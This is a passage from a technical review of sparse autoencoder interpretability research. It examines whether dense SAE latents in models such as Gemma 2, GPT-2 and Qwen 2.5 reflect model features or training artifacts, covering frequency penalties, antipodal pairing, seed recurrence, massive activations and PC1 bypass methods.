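The effect on interpretability is harder to judge. To score a latent, the researchers gave a language model passages that activated it to different degrees or not at all. The model wrote an explanation and used it to predict how other passages would rank by the latent's strongest activation in each. The unweighted average scores showed no clear pattern, though TopK and Gated SAEs were slightly ahead. On the frequency-weighted score, the new SAEs tended to do better than standard JumpReLU SAEs, although Gated SAEs seemed best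 when few latents were active.

For most types of SAE, the weighted score fell as the number of active latents rose. With the new penalty, the score rose again once the number of active latents passed a certain point, and Smith and colleagues have no good explanation for this. In standard and modified JumpReLU SAEs, more frequent latents scored lower on average at every level of sparsity, though some frequent latents in the modified SAEs still scored well.

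### Whether the penalty removes dense signals or splits them

An SAE can lose a high-frequency latent and still keep its signal. Several rarer latents could divide its tokens among them, as in the feature splitting seen in larger dictionaries. The table gives the penalties, in units of $\lambda$ and with $p_0 = 0.1$, for one latent that fires on half of all tokens and for two ways of dividing it.

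| Number of latents | Density of each | Total density | L0 penalty | Quadratic-frequency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

The L0 penalty is the same in all three cases, but the new penalty strongly favors splitting the latent. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that their method might split frequent latents into rarer ones that are just as uninterpretable, and that the same might be happening in Gated SAEs. The earlier counts from Gemma 2 9B are consistent with splitting in Gated SAEs, which had fewer dense latents than JumpReLU SAEs only at the higher cutoff.

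In the online discussion of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the DeepMind post about the penalty, a commenter made a stronger objection. The frequent latents might be the basis of a dense subspace or of a common feature with several dimensions, in which case they would be expected to fire often and to look uninterpretable individually. Splitting them could move the SAE further from the model's features even as its interpretability scores improved. The commenter also asked why the spread of the densities should matter. The rationale for the ordinary sparsity penalty is that it helps the SAE describe the activations compactly, but the new term seemed arbitrary.

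The team conceded much of this in their replies. In one, they called it "pretty plausible" that something pathological was happening and said they had released the idea because others might find it useful, not because they were confident in it. In another, they agreed that the penalty might have the wrong target but defended arbitrary training methods in general, saying that such methods often work well in machine learning when the evaluation measures what researchers care about. The commenter accepted the principle but doubted that auto-interpretation scores met that condition. This doubt is well founded for dense latents, since an SAE can lose a position latent without the loss showing up in the score.

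The penalty could also hide a signal by raising the threshold at which a latent starts to fire. In these SAEs, the sparsity penalty acts directly only on the thresholds, and the other weights adapt to improve the reconstruction. In the earlier example of a normally distributed signal, a threshold of 1.5 standard deviations gives each latent of the antipodal pair a density of only 0.07. The latents then do not fire on the weaker values, which account for about 48 per cent of the variance along that direction. The slightly worse reconstructions are consistent with such a loss but are not enough to locate it.

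Comparing two SAEs trained on the same activations, one with the penalty and one without, could distinguish these outcomes. If the penalty splits a dense latent, several new latents should fire on different subsets of the tokens it fired on, and their decoder directions should share a component. If the penalty raises the threshold, one latent should keep nearly the same direction but fire only on the strongest values. If the dense latent was an unnecessary mixture of sparse features, the new latents should have clearly different directions and individually predictable functions, and the SAE should lose little accuracy along the old direction.

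Sun and colleagues oppose penalties intended to remove dense latents, partly because of an experiment in which they removed the dense subspace and retrained the SAE. They would prefer SAEs that reserve some capacity for dense subspaces, or other methods that do not require features to be sparse. Rajamanoharan, a co-author of their paper, also helped develop one such penalty. Smith and colleagues had already suggested that some frequent latents might be legitimate and others pathological, in which case a penalty on frequency alone would be too crude.

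### Frequency penalties in Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind has nevertheless kept a form of the penalty. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe how they trained the new suite for the Gemma 3 models with two sparsity terms. The main one penalizes the squared difference between the number of active latents and a target $L_0^\star$:

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^\star}\,\big(\lVert f(x)\rVert_0 - L_0^\star\big)^2$$

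This term is also quadratic, but it depends only on how many latents are active on a token, not on whether they are the same ones every time. A secondary term penalizes high-frequency latents. McDougall and colleagues present the ability to add such a penalty as an advantage of JumpReLU SAEs, because the training method already estimates each latent's frequency. This makes the penalty practical, but it does not show whether the latents it suppresses represent something in the model.

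Other researchers remove very frequent latents after training, as Jedryszek and Crook did when they discarded latents with an activation density above 0.85 before testing the rest. Both practices affect what later studies can find. If an SAE from Gemma Scope 2 has fewer dense latents than one from the original suite, the penalty could be the cause rather than a difference between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. To compare the models, a researcher would need to train SAEs on both with the same loss, or measure the activations along the dense directions without relying on which latents fire.

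## Whether dense latents are features of the model or products of training

The title of *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* could mean any of three things:

1. The model's activations contain a subspace that varies on most tokens, and SAEs learn dense latents to reconstruct it.
2. Each dense latent points along a direction that the model itself uses.
3. Each of those directions has a function.

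The evidence for these claims varies considerably. An SAE could reconstruct a real subspace using latents with arbitrary directions, much as a map can use any pair of axes. Sun and colleagues argue that the subspace is real in general and that particular latents have functions, but they accept that individual latents may not line up with the model's own directions.

### Removing the dense subspace

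To find out where dense latents come from, Sun and colleagues trained a TopK SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and identified the subspace that its dense latents span. They then set the residual stream's component in that subspace to zero on every token and trained a new SAE on what remained. If training produced dense latents from any activations, new ones should have appeared in the remaining dimensions. Hardly any did, whether the SAE had 16,384 latents or 32,768. As a control, they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents and trained a third SAE, which still learned many dense latents.

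The new SAE used the same $k$, so less frequent latents must have taken the places of the missing dense ones. Training with a fixed $k$ therefore does not require dense latents, and something in the removed subspace leads to them.

Sun and colleagues also counted dense latents during training. The count levelled off within about 100,000 steps, so dense latents are not a sign of unfinished training. This plateau is weaker evidence against the view that the training objective creates them, because the objective stays the same throughout and any latents it creates would persist too.

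The control removes the same number of latents but probably not the same amount of variance, which could affect the comparison. If every latent has an activation of either 0 or 1, its variance is $p(1-p)$ for a density $p$. A latent with a density of 0.5 has a variance of 0.25, about 50 times that of a latent with a density of 0.005. The control may also remove more dimensions, because two latents pointing in opposite directions span only one. A hundred dense latents in 50 such pairs span 50 dimensions, while a hundred unpaired sparse latents span about 100.

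The mismatch only slightly weakens the claim that dense latents come from this subspace. It is a bigger problem for the claim that something other than variance makes the subspace special. An SAE reduces its error most by reconstructing the directions that vary most, so it might learn dense latents for any such direction, whether or not the model uses it. Matching the variance with sparse latents may be impossible, since replacing a hundred dense latents in the example above would take about 5,000 sparse ones, and the stream has only 2,304 dimensions. A researcher could instead train an SAE on artificial vectors drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. If that SAE learned as many dense latents, variance alone could explain them.

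The experiment also cannot distinguish a dense feature from a sum of sparse ones. Suppose 100 independent features each occur on 1 per cent of tokens and all have a positive component along one direction. At least one of them is present on $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63 per cent, of tokens. An SAE might learn a dense latent for that direction, and removing the direction would remove the latent, even though none of the 100 features is dense.

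### How latents cover a line or a plane

Sun and colleagues measure how nearly a latent has an opposite with an antipodality score. If latent $i$ has encoder direction $e_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, its score is

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(e_i, e_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity. Two latents that point in exactly opposite directions have cosines of −1 and −1, so each scores 1. If both cosines are −0.95, the score is 0.90. Two near-duplicates would also score close to 1, but the researchers found that high scores occurred only where both cosines were close to −1.

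The score rises strongly with density, and most latents with a density above 0.3 score above 0.9. The pattern holds in TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, and in JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. According to *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, the two latents in a pair never fire on the same token.

An SAE needs two latents for a line only if the activations along it fall on both sides of the level set by the SAE's bias. A rare feature that is either absent or present needs only one latent, because its values don't fall on both sides. The pairing is therefore evidence about how the activations are distributed, but it doesn't show that the model uses that particular line, as a two-dimensional example illustrates.

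Suppose a model stores two independent quantities, $p$ and $q$, along perpendicular directions, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One SAE has an antipodal pair along each direction. A second SAE has the same two pairs rotated by 45 degrees, so one pair measures $(p+q)/\sqrt{2}$ and the other $(q-p)/\sqrt{2}$. Both SAEs have a threshold of zero.

| | Pairs along $p$ and $q$ | Pairs rotated by 45 degrees |
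|---|---|---|
| Activations when $p = 3$ and $q = 1$ | 3 and 1 | 2.83 and 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Latents active per token | 2 | 2 |
| Density of each latent | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Antipodality score of each latent | 1 | 1 |

The first SAE is no better than the second on reconstruction error or number of active latents, and an SAE at any other angle would do as well. But each latent in the second SAE mixes $p$ and $q$ equally, so a researcher who tested one would find a correlation of 0.71 with $p$ and a correlation of the same strength with $q$.

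Sparse quantities do not have this problem. If $p$ and $q$ are each nonzero on only 10 per cent of tokens, independently, the first SAE uses an average of 0.2 latents per token. The rotated SAE needs two latents whenever either quantity is nonzero, which happens on 19 per cent of tokens, so it uses an average of 0.38. Sparsity therefore favours the model's own directions when features are rare, but does little to favour them when features are present on every token. For this reason, Sun and colleagues think that dense latents may span the right subspace without aligning with the model's own directions in it.

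### What recurs when training starts again

*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that SAEs trained from different random seeds find the same dense subspace but divide it into different latents, as expected if the choice of directions within the subspace is arbitrary. This supports the first claim in the list above and counts against the second. The names of individual dense latents should not be treated as a list of what the model represents, because another training run would require different names.

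However, an unstable latent is not necessarily noise. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied how latents depend on the training seed across several models, layers, dictionary sizes and types of SAE. They found that latents that don't recur across seeds still concentrate in subspaces that do, and they attribute much of the instability to ambiguity about the directions within a shared region. The unstable latents were mostly rare ones that respond to the surface form of words, and each had little effect on the model. Sparse latents, like dense ones, can therefore have arbitrary directions.

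The seed result also led Anthropic to suggest that some of the unexplained latents in its cross-layer transcoder make sense only in combination. But the dense latents there do not form antipodal pairs. Even the two whose interpretations are most clearly complementary, one for unlikely sentence endings and one for possible ones, have a cosine similarity of only −0.14. The researchers had not expected antipodal pairs, because a transcoder's latents describe what the MLPs do, and a model has no reason to write opposite vectors in complementary situations. Antipodal pairing therefore seems to come from the task that an SAE performs and is not a property of all dense units.

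### Different latents for the same principal component

Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that even the latents a model seems to depend on most can be products of the random seed. They trained TopK SAEs on the middle layers of ten models, from Pythia 70M to Llama 3.1 70B, using 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text and a $k$ of 64. They usually trained five SAEs per model from different seeds. To measure a latent's importance, they set it to zero in the SAE's reconstruction and recorded how much the language model's loss rose. They counted a latent as recurring in another run if that run had a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original's.

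Surprisingly, in seven of the ten models, the most important latents were less likely to recur in another run than latents chosen at random. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. The exceptions were Pythia 70M, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.

Delisle and Tan trace the reversal to massive activations, the few very large values that act as bias terms for attention. In the models studied, these values put 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance along the first principal component. Each SAE has to reconstruct this component, but many different sets of latents can do so. Delisle and Tan call the latents that each cover part of it "tiles". Each model had 38 to 106 tiles, about 1 per cent of its active dictionary, and at most 2.6 per cent of them recurred in another run.

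A simplified version of their proof shows how two runs can agree on the signal and disagree on the latents. Let $v$ be the direction of PC1 and $u$ any direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1. Take two latents with decoder directions

$$d_1 = 0.5\,v + 0.87\,u, \qquad d_2 = 0.5\,v - 0.87\,u$$

which also have length 1, apart from rounding. Their sum is $v$, so if both have an activation of $a$, they reconstruct a component of size $a$ along PC1, and their parts along $u$ cancel. A second run can use another perpendicular direction, $u'$, in place of $u$. Its latents reconstruct the same signal perfectly, but their cosine similarity with those of the first run is only 0.25.

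The cancellation also explains why these latents look important. Removing one of them leaves the other's part along $u$ uncancelled:

| Latents removed | Squared error along PC1 | Squared error outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| One | $0.25\,a^2$ | $0.75\,a^2$ |
| Both | $a^2$ | 0 |

Removing one latent therefore changes a part of the stream that the two latents together leave unchanged, and the change is large on tokens with massive activations because $a$ is very large there. To test this, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top-50 latent that lies outside PC1. In four of the models, this reproduced 88 to 100 per cent of the rise in loss.

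The rotated pairs span the same plane in every run, whereas the tiles of two runs may share only the line $v$. Delisle and Tan compared the subspaces spanned by latents unusually well aligned with PC1 across runs, using a measure that is 1 for identical subspaces. In Qwen 2.5 7B the average was 0.36, against 0.04 for random subspaces of the same sizes, so the subspaces of different runs partly overlap. The robust dense subspace in the workshop paper looks more like the plane spanned by the rotated pairs.

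The training objective determines how much the runs differ. Two slanted latents need a total activation of $2a$ to do what one latent along $v$ does with $a$, but TopK training does not penalise the size of activations. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty in GPT-2, the recurrence of the 50 most important latents rose from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1 per cent. In this case the signal is in the model, but which latents represent it depends on how they are trained.

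They also trained SAEs with a method they call bypass, which subtracts each vector's component along PC1, trains the SAE on the rest, and adds the component back to the SAE's output. The table gives the share of the 50 most important latents that recur in another run.

| Model | Standard SAE | SAE with PC1 removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 73.0% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 6.0% | 92.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6.0% | 99.5% |
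| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 87.0% | 93.5% |

Bypassing PC1 also made the reconstruction outside PC1 more accurate, by 33.9 per cent in Qwen 2.5 7B and by less than 5 per cent in the other models tested. But only 44 to 68 per cent of latents in the whole dictionary recurred with PC1 removed, so most latents that fail to recur do so for reasons other than PC1.

The effect might be smaller elsewhere, because this set-up used short texts and included the first position in the importance ranking. The texts had at most 128 tokens, so first tokens, where massive activations usually occur, made up an unusually large share of the data. For a publicly released SAE on Pythia 160M, PC1 accounted for 88 per cent of the variance in 128-token texts but 33 per cent in texts of 2,049 tokens. In GPT-2, leaving the first position out of the ranking raised recurrence from 5.5 to 70 per cent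 without retraining, so the unstable latents in that model matter mainly at the start of a text.

### Whether the unstable latents are dense

This result bears on dense latents only if the latents that reconstruct PC1 are dense. Delisle and Tan do not give their densities, but one can work out an average from the number of PC1-aligned latents and how many of them fire on tokens of each kind:

| Model | PC1-aligned latents | Active on an average token | Average density |
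|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67 | 3.7 | 5.5% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 68 | 3.0 | 4.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 106 | 27.6 | 26% |

The average firing rate exceeds the usual cutoff of 10 per cent only in Qwen 2.5 7B. In GPT-2, at most 36 of the 67 latents could exceed it, and the true number may be much smaller. Much of their activity in GPT-2 comes in bursts on the 1.4 per cent of tokens with very long vectors, where about 63 of the 64 active latents align with PC1, compared with about 3 on ordinary tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, such latents rarely fire, because they are active almost exclusively on the first token of a text.

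The challenge therefore applies directly to dense latents in Qwen 2.5 7B and only partly, if at all, to those in the other three models. It applies least to Gemma 2 2B, the source of most of the evidence for dense features. Two of that model's latents lie very close to PC1, and both recur in every run. A single line with very large variance seems easier for SAEs to find consistently than the directions within a plane.

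These two latents resemble the antipodal pair that Sun and colleagues found along the first principal component of the same model's activations, which still has no known interpretation. *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* had earlier reported that dense latents align with the leading principal components, but Sun and colleagues' fuller study found this only for the first component.

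Delisle and Tan provide some evidence about what PC1 does in Gemma 2 2B. They tried to predict five quantities from a token's component along it: the entropy of the output, the surprisal of the next token, the frequency of the current token, its position, and how much attention goes to the first token. PC1 predicted none of them better than the best few of 32 random directions. They then changed the component and measured the loss:

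| Component along PC1 | Loss in Gemma 2 2B (nats) |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.004 |
| Set to its overall average | 3.188 |
| Set to its average at the same position in the text | 3.007 |

The model seems to rely on the component's dependence on position, probably because the first token differs from all the others, and on almost nothing else about it. This would fit a direction that carries the attention-sink signal.

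It is too early to interpret the taxonomy's pair the same way, because the two studies may concern different directions. PC1 accounts for about 77 per cent of the variance in Gemma 2 2B when the start-of-sequence token is included. Without special tokens, the leading direction accounts for only 15 per cent, and Google DeepMind excluded those tokens when it trained the SAEs used in the taxonomy. Repeating the prediction and replacement tests on ordinary tokens alone would show whether the taxonomy's pair has its own function.

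### Which directions have a demonstrated function

Sun and colleagues propose roles for several kinds of dense latents in Gemma 2 2B. Causal evidence supports the proposed role only for nullspace latents (one pair in particular) and context-binding latents, and the steering experiment on context-binding latents lacked a control direction of similar variance. The evidence for position and meaningful-word latents is correlational, and the evidence for alphabet latents comes only from their weights.

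Intervening on a latent can have the expected effect even if the latent does not match one of the model's own directions. In the rotated example, removing the variation along $(p+q)/\sqrt{2}$ removes half the variance of $p$ and half that of $q$. If the model uses $p$ to predict full stops, those predictions will change, even though the latent is an arbitrary mixture. Causal evidence for a latent therefore shows that its direction contains something the model uses, but not that the model uses that direction as a unit.

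Latent 14325 changed the output's entropy far more than the other nullspace latents did. If the SAE had divided the nullspace at random, several latents might have shared the effect more evenly. Training more SAEs from different seeds would help test whether the division was random. If each SAE contained a latent with nearly the same direction and effect, that direction would probably be a feature of the model.

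The cancellation between tiles is another reason to distrust importance scores that measure only the rise in loss. Delisle and Tan checked such scores against one behavior, the choice between "is" and "are". They selected five latents from the 50 most important and replaced their activations with those from a sentence whose subject had the other grammatical number. An edit succeeded if it switched the model's preferred verb and a similar edit for a non-subject noun did not. The table gives success rates with and without PC1-aligned latents in the ranking.

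| Model | All latents ranked | PC1-aligned latents excluded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0% | 31.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 4.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8% | 64.8% |

In the first three models, the latents whose removal did the most damage were useless for this task. They may still have a function, since the signal they reconstruct supports attention throughout the text.

Sun and colleagues ablated latent 14325 by changing the residual stream itself along one direction, not by removing one term from an SAE's reconstruction, so the effect cannot come from leaving another term uncancelled. A similar method could test the role of position without relying on any single latent, by shifting the residual stream along the direction in the dense subspace that best predicts position.

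### Giving dense directions a part of their own

If sparsity cannot identify dense directions, an SAE could represent them separately instead of suppressing them with a frequency penalty. Bypass does this for one direction. It stores the component along PC1 as a signed number, so it needs no antipodal pair, and the sparse latents reconstruct the rest. The extra number accounts for only part of the improvement. With 63 sparse latents and one PC1 coefficient, Delisle and Tan kept between 68 and 80 per cent of the gain in accuracy in GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B and Gemma 2 2B, and 99.4 per cent in Qwen 2.5 7B.

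In a small test on Pythia 160M, removing one component raised the recurrence of the 50 most important latents from 4 to 86 per cent. Removing more brought little further benefit, with recurrence staying between 74 and 90 per cent for up to 50 components. The test measured stability rather than density, so it does not show how many dense latents remained. Bypass also selects its direction by variance, so a dense direction with a clear function but modest variance would stay in the sparse part.

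Sun and colleagues removed the dense subspace and retrained an SAE. Their setup is close to a more general design, in which the removed part is added back to the SAE's output. This would give a dense part with many dimensions and a sparse part with hardly any dense latents. They used the experiment only to find where dense latents come from.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a subspace as the unit instead of a single direction. Its dictionary consists of blocks, each with several decoder directions, and only the blocks with the largest activations remain active on a token. A penalty lets each block use fewer dimensions than it has available. One block could cover the whole plane of $p$ and $q$, so the SAE would not need to choose an angle. But the design has no separate dense part, so a block that was active on every token would always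 take up one of the limited number of places for active blocks.

Both approaches keep the subspace but don't determine which directions within it the model uses. Independent component analysis might help, because it uses the shapes of the signals' distributions. It looks for directions along which the signals are as independent as possible, and it can recover the original directions if the signals are independent and at most one is normally distributed. Position in a text that fills the context is evenly distributed, not normally distributed. But position in the sentence and position in the paragraph are not independent, so the method could still mix them.
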